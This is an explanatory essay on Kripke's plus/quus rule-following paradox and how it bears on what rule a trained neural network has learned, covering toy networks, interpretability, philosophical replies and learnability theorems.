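# The underdetermination of a neural network's learned rule by its behaviour and internal states

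## Plus, quus and the question for trained networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. People run a training procedure to set these numbers instead of choosing each one themselves. The procedure changes the numbers step by step until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The collection is always finite, and people then use the network on inputs outside the collection.

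A rule here means a function or procedure that gives an answer for every input in its domain, including inputs nobody has tried. Many rules fit any finite set of examples but give different answers elsewhere. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a hypothesis when it fits an incompatible one equally well, and a network's behaviour on its examples underdetermines the rule it has learned in this sense. Researchers can also look inside the network, at its adjustable numbers and the intermediate results it computes, but they disagree about how far this narrows the choice.

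### Kripke's example

The best-known version of the problem concerns a person. The American philosopher Saul Kripke published it in 1982 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a short book about a paradox he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that a woman has done many additions in her life and that every number in them was under 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that, if she wants to use the word "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she has meant by "plus" all along is a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

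x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both under 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her record does not refute him. Both functions give 22 for 12 + 10 and 110 for 55 + 55. Counting from zero, plus and quus agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of numbers under 57, so she could have worked through every pair without producing any evidence either way. They differ at 68 + 57, where quus gives 5 because neither number is under 57.

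Kripke's sceptic grants her perfect recall of everything she has done and full access to her own mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. He also agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He doubts whether "plus", as she used it, stood for the sum, and he goes on to deny that any fact about her settles this. That is a far stronger claim than saying that her record, a finite list of small sums, fits both functions. Anyone can check the weaker claim with simple arithmetic.

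The numbers 57 and 5 are arbitrary. If someone has added numbers up to a million, a version of quus with a higher threshold still fits their past answers, and any other wrong answer could replace 5, so there are infinitely many candidate rules. The same problem arises outside addition. A child asked to continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 may say 111, and *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) gives a rule that makes her answer correct, which is to write down the roots of (x−1)(x−3)(x−5)(x−7)(x−111) = 0. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls Kripke's similar example from ordinary language. A "tabair" is any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair found there. If someone has never seen furniture there, their past uses of "table" fit tables and tabairs equally well.

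### The same case in a small network

A network can stand in for the woman. The simplest one that can add has two inputs, a and b, and computes

output = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Suppose they start at 0.3 and 0.8. Given the inputs 20 and 30, the network outputs 6 + 24 = 30, but the training example gives 50. The training procedure nudges both weights in the direction that would have reduced the error, then moves on to the next example. After many such steps both weights settle at 1, and the network adds. Training here means only this repeated adjustment, and the principle is the same in a network with billions of weights.

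Now give the network one more part, a unit that takes the first number, subtracts 56, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. A third weight, v, connects this unit to the output:

output = w₁ × a + w₂ × b + v × (the unit's value)

An activation is the value that part of a network takes while processing a given input. Activations can change from one input to the next, while weights stay fixed after training. If all the training examples are sums of numbers under 57, the extra unit's activation is zero on every one of them. Changing v then has no effect on the outputs or errors for those examples, so a training procedure that uses only the errors leaves v at its starting value.

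Suppose v started at −10. On 68 + 57, the unit's activation is 68 − 56 = 12, so the output is 125 − 120 = 5. The table compares this network with the two functions.

| Sum | Plus | Quus | Network with v = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 + 3 | 63 | 5 | 23 |
| 3 + 60 | 63 | 5 | 63 |

So the network matches quus on Kripke's own sum, 68 + 57, but computes a different function, which agrees with addition on numbers under 57 and depends on the order of the two numbers. The value v = −10 was chosen to produce that match. Weights usually start much nearer zero, and with v = −0.1 the network would answer 123.8, which is closer to the correct 125 but still wrong. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) reports that training itself produced what the paper calls a quus, in machines that had learned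 short binary sums but got no sum of two 100-bit numbers right.

The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training examples come from and how often each input occurs. In this example, it consists of pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, all equally likely. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training distribution does not contain or almost never produces, such as 68 + 57. Frequency matters because if the examples went up to 100 but only one in a million had a number above 56, the extra unit would hardly ever be active, and training would have very few examples to correct it with.

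Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Its practitioners often look for a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that produces some behaviour. One way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and observing the effect on the output. Ablating the extra unit, by holding its activation at zero, changes the output for 68 + 57 from 5 to 125 but changes none of the outputs for the 3,249 sums in the training distribution. A researcher who looked only at those sums would reasonably conclude that the unit does nothing and that the circuit for addition consists of w₁ and w₂.

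### Outputs, procedures and mistakes

The question "Which rule has this network learned?" can mean any of three things: what output the network gives for every input, including untried ones; what procedure it uses to produce those outputs; or what rule determines whether an output is a mistake. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

A question about a network's outputs is about a function in the mathematical sense, which is just a pairing of inputs with answers. The last column of the table shows part of one. Anyone with a copy of the network can find any single entry by feeding in the sum. This is an advantage over Kripke's sceptic and the person he challenges, who argue about what she meant in the past. But the function has too many entries for anyone to check them all.

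Two networks can agree on every answer and still compute the answers differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* opens with the question of what month it will be six months after August. Some people count through the months until they reach February. Others picture the months in a circle and see that February lies opposite August. A network could be built on each method to add any number of months from 0 to 11 to any of the twelve months, which makes 144 questions. The counting network would step through September, October, November, December and January to reach February. The circle network would store each month as an angle, with January at 0° and 30° between neighbours. August would be at 210°, and adding six months, or 180°, would give 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of February. The two networks would give the same answers to all 144 questions,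 so no test of their answers alone could tell them apart.

Ablation could distinguish the two networks. If a researcher removes the counting network's step for December, the network fails on August plus six but still handles February plus three, because that count never reaches December. The circle network has no such step. It might represent an angle with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. If the researcher deleted the coordinate that separates 30° from 330°, the network would confuse February with December.

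The procedure a network uses matters when a question falls outside the 144 on the list. Suppose another network stores the 144 answers in a table and looks them up. If the question is which month comes fourteen months after August, counting leads to October, and so does turning the circle by 420°. The table has no fourteenth column, so the output of the network that uses it depends on incidental details of how its makers built it. A person who knows the procedure can work out answers that nobody has yet observed, which isn't possible from the past answers alone.

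Tests of real systems give some reason to distinguish a network's outputs from its procedure. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, an explicit digit-by-digit rule for addition and told them to write out every step. On 100 problems with five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. The written steps are themselves output and may differ from whatever the network computes internally, but the result does show that we can't infer from a correct sum alone that a model used the rule in the prompt.

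Whether an output is a mistake depends on which function it is judged against. When the small network outputs 5 for 68 + 57, an engineer who wanted an adding machine calls it an error, but 5 is correct by the standard of quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses of "correct". In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anybody means by "plus". In the metalinguistic sense, 125 is the correct answer to the question only if the plus sign stands for addition. The sceptic attacks correctness in the metalinguistic sense.

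A complete list of a network's outputs would not show which of them are mistakes. Suppose a network gives 41 for 23 + 19. That is wrong by both plus and quus, but another function matches all the network's outputs, including the 41, and by that function the network never errs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about people: facts about what a speaker would answer seem to be of a different kind from facts about what she ought to answer. For a network, the standard normally comes from the people who built it and what they wanted it for. They cannot base it on the training examples alone, because those were all sums of numbers under 57, which fit quus as well as plus.

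### Why it matters in practice

No one can test a network on every possible input. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so a test of a million pairs covers one in a hundred trillion. A sequence of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to test. Developers test a small sample of inputs and then release the system to people who will enter inputs that were never tested.

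The usual precaution is to hold back some examples during training and score the network on those. This catches a network that has only stored its training examples, but not one that has learned quus, if the held-back sums also use only numbers under 57, because plus and quus both score 100% on them. It is worth adding out-of-distribution inputs, which would have exposed the small network at once if someone had tried a large number in the first position. But Barman and colleagues argue that this only adds more cases to a finite record. Some version of quus with a higher threshold would still pass the larger test.

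The same researchers found that similar test scores can conceal a large difference between models. They took 214 school-level word problems and paired each with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different quantities. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the variants directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When each model had to write a general formula for the original problem and apply it to the variant, the scores were 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger quantities, those scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Both models are fairly small by current standards, and stronger ones might well do better.

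The reason for the fall is less clear. On the 191 problems where the larger model wrote the correct formula, it applied the formula correctly 181 times with the ordinary quantities and 90 times with the largest. The model may have the right rule and make mistakes in long calculations, as people do, or it may have been using another method all along that works only for modest numbers. The figures fit both explanations. A buyer would want to know which is true, because a calculator could fix mistakes in long calculations.

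This is one reason to look inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting how a network will behave in new situations among the field's aims. This is easy for the small network above, because anyone who reads its three weights can see that something goes wrong once the first number passes 56, without having to try 68 + 57. Nobody can read a network with billions of weights this way. Researchers have to simplify it first, and the simplification is likely to drop a unit that stays at zero on every familiar input.

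## Kripke's argument and the replies to it

Kripke took the problem from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 185, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write series of numbers by adding 2 and has done exercises up to 1,000. His teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, and he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, but the pupil thinks he has gone on in the same way. The teacher can't correct him by pointing to his earlier work, because it fits "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" as well as it fits "add 2".

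Section 201 gives the general form of the paradox. Any action fits a rule under some interpretation and breaks it under another, so no rule could settle what anyone should do, and there would be no such thing as following a rule or breaking one. Kripke built his book around this section. He offered the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he went on to describe. Later in section 201, Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding.

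### What the sceptic asks

The sceptic's challenge differs from the problem of induction raised by David Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect the future to resemble the past. Bread has always nourished people, but that record is consistent with the next loaf poisoning them. Hume's doubter agrees that the next loaf will either nourish or poison, and that eating it would show which. Future answers don't settle what someone means by "plus" in the same way. Suppose the woman who has only ever added numbers under 57 answers 125 tomorrow, and gives the correct sum every time for the rest of her life. The sceptic can accept all of that and still say that, from tomorrow on, she is misusing her own word.

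The sceptic wants to know what makes it true that the woman meant plus. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate, calls this a constitutive question because it asks what meaning something consists in, not how anyone could know about it. He reasons that the sceptic grants the woman knowledge of every fact about herself, so ignorance can't explain why she fails to name the fact that made "plus" stand for plus. Not everyone accepts this reading. Hannah Ginsborg defends an epistemological one, and Crispin Wright thinks a good answer must also explain how people know what they mean without inferring it from evidence.

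The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the woman meant plus, some fact made it so.
2. That fact must rule out quus and every function like it, and it must show why 125 is the answer she should give.
3. No fact does both.
4. So she did not mean plus, or anything else.
5. The present will soon be past, so the same goes for what she means now, and for everyone else.

Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable". Almost all of his argument is a defence of step 3, in which he takes the possible facts in turn and rejects each. A critic can therefore resist the argument by showing that he rejected one of them too quickly or by finding one that he left out.

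### The facts that Kripke rejects

The woman's past sums can't show which function she meant, since they fit both. But she may say that she learned addition as a method rather than a list of sums: count out x marbles, count out y more, push the two heaps together and count the result. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. She can explain "count" with further instructions, but he can reinterpret those too, and eventually she has to apply some word without any instruction for applying it.

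Dispositions look more promising. A disposition is what a person or thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A fragile glass, for example, would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. If someone had asked the woman for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. This seems to be a fact about how she was last year, and it seems to rule out quus. Kripke makes three objections, usually called finitude, error and normativity.

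The finitude objection is that her dispositions cover only finitely many sums. If she read one digit a second for eighty years, she would read about 2.5 billion digits. She would die before she finished reading two numbers with three billion digits each, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can define a new version of quus that matches plus for all the numbers she could ever add and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions then fit both functions, just as her past answers did.

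The error objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she is adding badly, but if her dispositions settle what she means, she means some other function and 28 is the right answer. Boghossian makes the same point about words for things. Someone may be disposed to say "horse" when he sees a horse or a horsey-looking cow on a dark night. If the word means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and he can never misapply it. We can't leave out the mistaken dispositions, because we can't tell which ones are mistaken without already knowing what he means.

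The objection from normativity is harder to state. If the woman meant plus, she should say 125, but a disposition only concerns what she would say. Kripke thinks this gap would remain even if her dispositions matched addition perfectly. How serious the gap is depends on what "should" means. Boghossian takes it to mean only that words have conditions of correct use. He thinks a theorist who could pick out just the right dispositions, without mentioning meaning, might have explained everything that needs explaining. Some philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi and Kathrin Glüer, deny that meaning places any obligation on a speaker. That seems plausible, because someone who wants to mislead her questioner can say 130 and still mean plus by "plus". The objections from finitude and error are stronger, since they don't depend on settling this dispute.

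Kripke gives much the same reply to the idea that the woman is like a machine built to add, because machines are finite and break down. He then considers the argument that plus is a simpler function than quus, and that a scientist with two theories that fit the data will normally prefer the simpler one. Kripke replies that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses once they know what each one claims, but the sceptic is asking what fact either hypothesis could be about. Besides, the woman doesn't look over her old sums and infer that she probably meant plus.

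Kripke rejects the suggestion that meaning plus is an experience with its own feel, which she knows by introspection. Even if she got a special headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, she could not work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5. A mental picture does not determine what a word means either. Someone who thinks of a drawing of a cube when he hears "cube" can still interpret the drawing so that it fits a triangular prism.

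The last candidate comes from Gottlob Frege, a German logician who held that words express senses, abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. The sense of "plus" would settle the sum of every pair of numbers, however large. But there is presumably a sense for quus too, and the woman must have grasped one and not the other. Whatever goes on in her mind when she grasps a sense is finite, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a grasp of plus rather than quus.

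### Kripke's appeal to the community

Kripke distinguishes two ways of responding to the sceptic. Someone who offers a straight solution identifies the fact that the sceptic says is missing, while someone who offers a sceptical solution concedes that there is no such fact and argues that people can go on talking about meaning anyway. Kripke develops a sceptical solution on Wittgenstein's behalf and compares it to Hume's account of causation. Hume could find no necessary connection between cause and effect, so he explained talk of causes by the habits people form when they see one event regularly follow another.

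In Kripke's version, we ask when people are entitled to say "She means plus" and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true. If we consider the woman alone, she gives whatever answer she is inclined to give, and there are no circumstances in which anyone could say that the inclination is wrong. Other people make that judgment possible. A teacher, for example, will say that a child has learned to add once enough of the child's answers agree with the teacher's own, especially on easy sums, and the remaining mistakes look like slips in the usual method. Answering 5 for 68 + 57 would not look like such a slip. People then rely on the child for sums, as someone buying five apples relies on the grocer to count as she does. This practice works only because people's answers mostly agree, and Kripke doesn't explain that agreement by saying that they have all grasped the same rule.

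Kripke is describing when people make claims about meaning, and he explicitly refuses to say what makes those claims true, so his account does not mean that 125 is the sum because most people say so. However, he thinks it follows from this account that nobody considered in isolation can mean anything.

Boghossian argues that Kripke hasn't ruled out a solitary language. We could just as well adopt the practice of saying that Jones means addition if he has given the sum in reply to most questions so far. That condition mentions nobody except Jones. Kripke can't object to the word "sum", because his sceptic never doubted the facts of arithmetic. Boghossian also thinks that the communal test depends on the solitary one. If I knew that drink or old age had made me unreliable at arithmetic, it would be absurd to require Jones to agree with me. I would want his answers to match mine only when mine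 were right, which makes my answers irrelevant to the test. Even if our own practice does refer to the community, that is a fact about our language and doesn't show that every language must work that way.

A deeper worry about the claim that statements about meaning do not state facts is that it extends to everything anyone says. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means. "Snow is white" would be false if "white" meant green. So if there is no fact about what sentences mean, there is no fact about whether they are true. Boghossian also argues that the claim contradicts itself. To say that some meaningful sentences are not candidates for truth, one has to treat truth as a real property that sentences can have or lack. Whether a sentence is true must then be a matter of fact, which the claim denies. Calling all statements about meaning false is no better, since a sentence has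 to mean something before it can be false.

George Wilson's reading avoids some of this. He takes the sceptic to refute only one picture of meaning, in which a speaker first singles out a function and then ties a word to it. On his reading, Kripke's solution still allows for other kinds of facts about meaning. Wilson's critics doubt that he can say what those facts are without raising the original problem again.

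Looking for the missing fact in how other people are disposed to use a word raises the same problems as looking for it in one speaker's dispositions. A community has finitely many members with finite lives, so there are numbers that none of them could add. Its members also share many of their mistakes. Boghossian says that if a cow on a dark night fools one person, it can fool 17,000 people like him, and then "horse" would mean "horse or cow" for all of them. Wright once held a view like the community one, but Wright (1984) agrees that the community ultimately fares no better than the isolated speaker if we want a meaning that settles correct use independently of anyone's verdict.

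### Better conditions, better dispositions

Many philosophers think Kripke gave up on dispositions too early. Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary dispositions are not finite in the way Kripke assumes. A glass would break if someone struck it on any of endlessly many surfaces, at any time or place, including a planet near Alpha Centauri. It could not survive the journey, but we still say it would be fragile there. Perhaps the woman is likewise disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers, and only her short life and limited memory prevent her from doing so.

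Kripke had anticipated something like this, and asked how anyone could know what she would say if her brain were stuffed with extra matter. Jerry Fodor replied that scientists don't need that sort of knowledge, since physicists state laws for ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if a gas were ideal. In 1989 Boghossian agreed with Fodor on this point, but warned that some idealisations prove nothing. For example, a tortoise would outrun a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't show that a tortoise can outrun a hare. He thought nobody had a systematic account of which idealisations are legitimate, and that it was up to Kripke to show that the one about the brain isn't.

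By 2015 he had turned against the idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine the woman adding numbers beyond her reach, we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this shows she could become world champion. This seems right about the idealisation Blackburn needs, which changes the woman herself, though it doesn't show that every idealisation fails. There is also more than one way to change her. She would give sums with one kind of extra brain matter and 5 with another, and it would be circular to choose the first kind because it lets her go on adding.

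Blackburn also argues that large sums can be built out of small ones. Column addition needs only 200 different steps, one for each pair of digits with or without a 1 carried over, and the woman can do all of them. The answer to a sum with three billion digits would then be whatever she would reach by repeating these steps often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, and whether she follows any rule is the point at issue. Without that assumption, her behaviour is equally consistent with a procedure that changes after the two-billionth column. Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, finds a similar assumption at an earlier stage. Anyone who says that she always responds to the plus sign in a certain way has already grouped many different marks together as the same sign, and what makes them the same is another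 question about how to go on from a finite number of cases.

Some theorists answer the error objection by looking for good conditions, in which a person can't misapply a word. The word then means whatever he would apply it to in those conditions. Fred Dretske proposed the conditions in which the person learned the word. Others, such as Ruth Millikan, appeal to the functions for which natural selection favoured our capacities. Any such account must describe the good conditions without mentioning what anyone means or believes, or it will be circular.

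Boghossian's main argument in 1989 was that nobody could specify, without mentioning what beliefs are about, conditions in which a person can't misidentify something. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He might think so because he believes that magpies look like that, that magpies are the only birds nearby, or even that the Pope has called this bird a magpie and is always right. Endlessly many combinations of beliefs could mislead him, and the conditions would have to exclude them all. To say which beliefs to exclude without mentioning what they are about, the theorist would already need an account of what makes a belief about magpies rather than currawongs, which is what the theory was meant to provide.

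Boghossian presents this as the sketch of an argument, and it works best against a theory on which mistakes are impossible in certain conditions. Jared Warren sets a weaker requirement in his 2020 paper *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster*. ("Kripkenstein" is a common nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him.) He proposes that someone means addition by "+" if she has a stable disposition to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering fumes, interferes with her general thinking. Her disposition is stable if her wrong answers become an ever smaller share of the total as the number of questions grows. She can still make mistakes in normal conditions, but it must be reasonable to be nearly certain that she will give the sum.

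The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone could meet these conditions while meaning a function like quus. She would always give the sum, even where it was the wrong answer for the function she meant. To exclude her, Warren would have to add that people answer correctly in normal conditions, but what counts as correct depends on what they mean. Warren can reasonably reply that on his theory there could be no such person, because having the disposition is what meaning addition amounts to. The objection therefore comes close to assuming that his theory is false. But this reply doesn't work for functions that differ from addition only where her dispositions give out, because there the disposition doesn't favour addition over the other function.

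Smith is also a problem for Warren. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and need a carry. She gets all of those wrong even when she is sober and well rested, and practice does not make her errors less frequent. By Warren's test, she does not mean addition. He could accept that result or point to her other dispositions. If someone put two heaps of nineteen marbles in front of her, she might count them and withdraw her answer. Henry Jackman defends a theory in which all of a person's dispositions together settle what she means, and he argues that Kripke's objections only work against theories that treat dispositions one at a time. This is probably the best form of dispositional theory. Its defenders still have to explain why her willingness to correct herself counts for more than her habit of not carrying, and they can't give as their reason that the correction is right.

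### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis, an American philosopher, defends the obvious answer, that the woman means plus, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argues that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is doing something different, and nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to do something different. He supports this with a claim about the world, that some properties are more natural than others. Perfectly natural properties, such as having a certain electric charge, make the things that share them alike, and other properties are natural to a lesser degree. Addition is not perfectly natural, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two unlike cases with an "or".

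According to Lewis, a word means whatever the best overall theory of the speaker assigns to it. That theory has to fit how she uses the word, and where several meanings fit, it must assign the most natural one. The same principle makes "green" mean green and not grue, Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before some date and blue after it. Lewis therefore doesn't need the woman to have any disposition towards numbers with three billion digits.

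Lewis's appeal to naturalness resembles the appeal to simplicity that Kripke rejected, but Kripke was considering simplicity as evidence for a fact whose nature remained a mystery. In Lewis's theory, naturalness is part of what makes it true that she means plus. Lewis therefore tells the sceptic what the fact is, so half of Kripke's objection no longer applies.

The other half still does, since the woman knows what she means without consulting a theory of natural properties. Wright raised this difficulty for the appeal to simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to Lewis, whose theory also seems to make our knowledge of our own meanings mysterious. Lewis's defenders could answer that people often know a thing without knowing what it consists in, as everyone knew what water was before the discovery of its chemical formula. Boghossian objects more directly that he sees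 no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Charge counts as natural because of its place in the laws of physics, and it is unclear what would make plus natural. Those laws also involve addition, since masses and charges add, but it would take more argument to show that this makes the function itself natural. Others complain that Lewis lets the world determine the speaker's meaning for her. That seems exaggerated, because she could read Kripke's book and decide to use "plus" for quus, and her decision would then be part of the use that the best theory has to fit.

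James Shaw has recently defended a version that doesn't rely on Lewis's metaphysics. He says we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue from the clear cases, in the everyday sense of "regular" and "uniform". The sceptic will ask what makes one continuation more uniform than another, as the pupil in section 185 would. At some point Shaw and Lewis both have to answer that one continuation simply is more uniform. This is a weakness only if the sceptic was entitled to ask for a reason at that point.

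### Meaning without a reduction

In *Skepticism about Meaning* (1997), Scott Soames thinks the sceptic's argument seems persuasive because the sceptic uses "determine" in two senses, one metaphysical and one epistemic. Facts determine what the woman meant in the metaphysical sense if they could not all hold while she meant something else. They determine it in the epistemic sense if someone who knew them could work out what she meant by reasoning alone. Facts can determine something in the first sense but not the second. If a lake is full of H₂O then it must be full of water, but nobody could have found that out just by thinking about hydrogen and oxygen.

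Kripke inspects each candidate fact and asks whether "she meant plus" follows from it. At best, this shows that the facts about her behaviour and brain don't determine her meaning in the epistemic sense. To conclude that she meant nothing, the sceptic must show that they don't determine it in the metaphysical sense, which requires that someone exactly like her, with the same brain, history and surroundings, could have meant quus. Most people would say this is impossible, and Soames sees no argument in Kripke that should change their minds.

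This is a strong objection to the sceptic's conclusion, but it leaves his question unanswered. Chemists can explain why H₂O boils, freezes and dissolves salt as water does, so the connection between H₂O and water isn't mysterious. Nobody has similarly explained why the facts about the woman determine that she means plus. Some philosophers now also reject the claim that exact duplicates must mean the same thing. Boghossian argued in 2015 that the finitude objection counts against this claim if what people mean is fully definite, and Hattiangadi has argued that facts about meaning can vary while all the physical facts stay the same.

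They can say this because one candidate remains: meaning plus may be a primitive state, which can't be explained in terms of dispositions, experiences or anything else. Kripke considers this suggestion briefly and calls it desperate. He says it leaves the nature of the state mysterious and doesn't explain how people know they are in it. He also finds it hard to see how a finite state of a finite mind could rule out every interpretation like quus.

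Boghossian thinks this is the weakest part of Kripke's book. We already knew that a thought can be about endlessly many cases, and calling this strange isn't an objection. Kripke would need either a reason to believe that every real fact reduces to facts of another kind, or a separate argument that irreducible facts about meaning are impossible, and he gives neither. Boghossian's own version of the view applies to thoughts. He finds it implausible that each word in a public language has its own primitive state, and expects that we can explain what words mean by what people think and intend. He also admits that if the content of the woman's thought is something more than the physical state of her brain, it is hard to see how it could help cause her hand to write 125.

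John McDowell's defence starts from the rest of section 201, where Wittgenstein says that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. McDowell rejects the sceptic's assumption that whatever is in the woman's mind, whether an instruction, an image or a Fregean sense, does nothing until she interprets it. On that assumption, each interpretation needs another, without end. On his view, someone who understands "plus" sees 125 as the answer without first choosing a reading of the word.

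But then it is hard to say how the rule guides her. Wright suggested in 2007 that in the most basic cases nothing guides her. Boghossian has also argued that if she has to infer from the rule what to do in each case, the regress returns, because making an inference is itself following a rule. Alexander Miller answers that someone with the right training applies the rule directly, without inference. He describes the training as training in following rules, and accepts that nobody can describe it in more basic terms. A philosopher who holds this view can agree with Soames that an exact duplicate of the woman would also mean plus, but has to give up explaining why.

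## How one training set leaves several rules open

More than one rule fits a given set of training examples. When there are finitely many possible inputs, we can count exactly how many rules fit the examples.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a network takes a form with ten yes-or-no questions and either accepts or rejects it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the form. If the training examples give the right answer for 1,000 of them, the other 24 could each go either way, so 2²⁴ functions, about 16.8 million, fit every example. Exactly half of these functions accept any given one of the 24 remaining forms, so taking the majority answer doesn't help.

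*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the general result. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the examples, and an equal share of them gives each possible answer to an unseen input. This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which many people know from David Wolpert's 1996 version. Across all the functions that fit the 1,000 examples, any learning procedure gets an average of 12 of the other 24 forms right. It gets 18 or more right for only about 1.1% of those functions.

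The theorem gives every function equal weight and counts only answers to inputs outside the training examples. In most of the 16.8 million functions, the answers for the last 24 forms look like the results of coin tosses. Real problems are rarely like that, so a procedure can still do far better than chance on them, and neural networks often do. Under the theorem, a procedure can beat chance only by favouring some functions over others, but the theorem doesn't specify which ones.

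Past experience alone can't provide that preference. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to whole problems, and show that if every possible next problem is equally likely, the problems a learner has already solved give it no information about the next one. They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps each of 19 numbers to one of the same 19. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives if its function returns that number. Suppose the first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with every function in equal proportion, one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than chance. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, the original population must have contained more of some functions than of others.

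### Learning with endless examples

With 24 more examples, the network's designers would have the answer for every form. But addition has infinitely many cases, which raises the question of whether an endless supply of examples would be enough. E. Mark Gold studied this question in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner receives one example at a time and guesses the rule after each. It identifies the rule in the limit if, after some finite number of examples, its guess is right and never changes again.

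By this standard, a learner can easily tell plus from quus. It lists plus first, then versions of quus with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and always guesses the first function on the list that fits the sums so far. If the true rule is quus with a threshold of 57, the learner settles on it after seeing one sum whose larger number is 56 and one with a number above 56. If the true rule is plus, the learner is right from the start but never has proof, because quus with a threshold above every number seen so far would also fit.

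Gold's best-known result is that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one, if it sees only sentences that belong to the language and is never told which strings do not. Suppose the infinite language consists of "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. An opponent can repeat "a" until the learner guesses the language whose only sentence is "a", which it must eventually do to succeed on that language. The opponent then alternates "a" and "aa" until the learner guesses the language with just those two sentences, then adds "aaa", and so on. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that language.

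Children and networks may still be able to learn a language from examples, because Gold required success on every language in the class, whatever order the sentences came in. His negative result need not apply to a learner that considers fewer languages or only has to be approximately right most of the time. Gold also showed that even very large classes can be learned if the learner also sees non-sentences labelled as such. But his positive results allow unlimited time, whereas training stops after a particular number of examples, and they don't establish whether the learner's guess is correct at that point. Barman and colleagues add that learning in the limit assumes that words keep the same meaning while the examples accumulate, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

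### What makes training favour one rule

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favour some candidate rules over others that fit the data equally well. In the small adding network from earlier, one source of it is the architecture, meaning the parts a network has and how they connect. Without the extra unit, no setting of the weights makes the network match quus. Another source is the initialisation, meaning the weights' starting values. The starting value of v determined the network's answer to 68 + 57.

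Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, changes this. If each step removes a thousandth of v, a starting value of −10 becomes about −0.0005 after 10,000 steps, and the unit hardly affects any answer. The training errors keep w₁ and w₂ close to 1, though the decay pulls them slightly below it. Trained this way on the same examples, the same network adds large numbers almost correctly.

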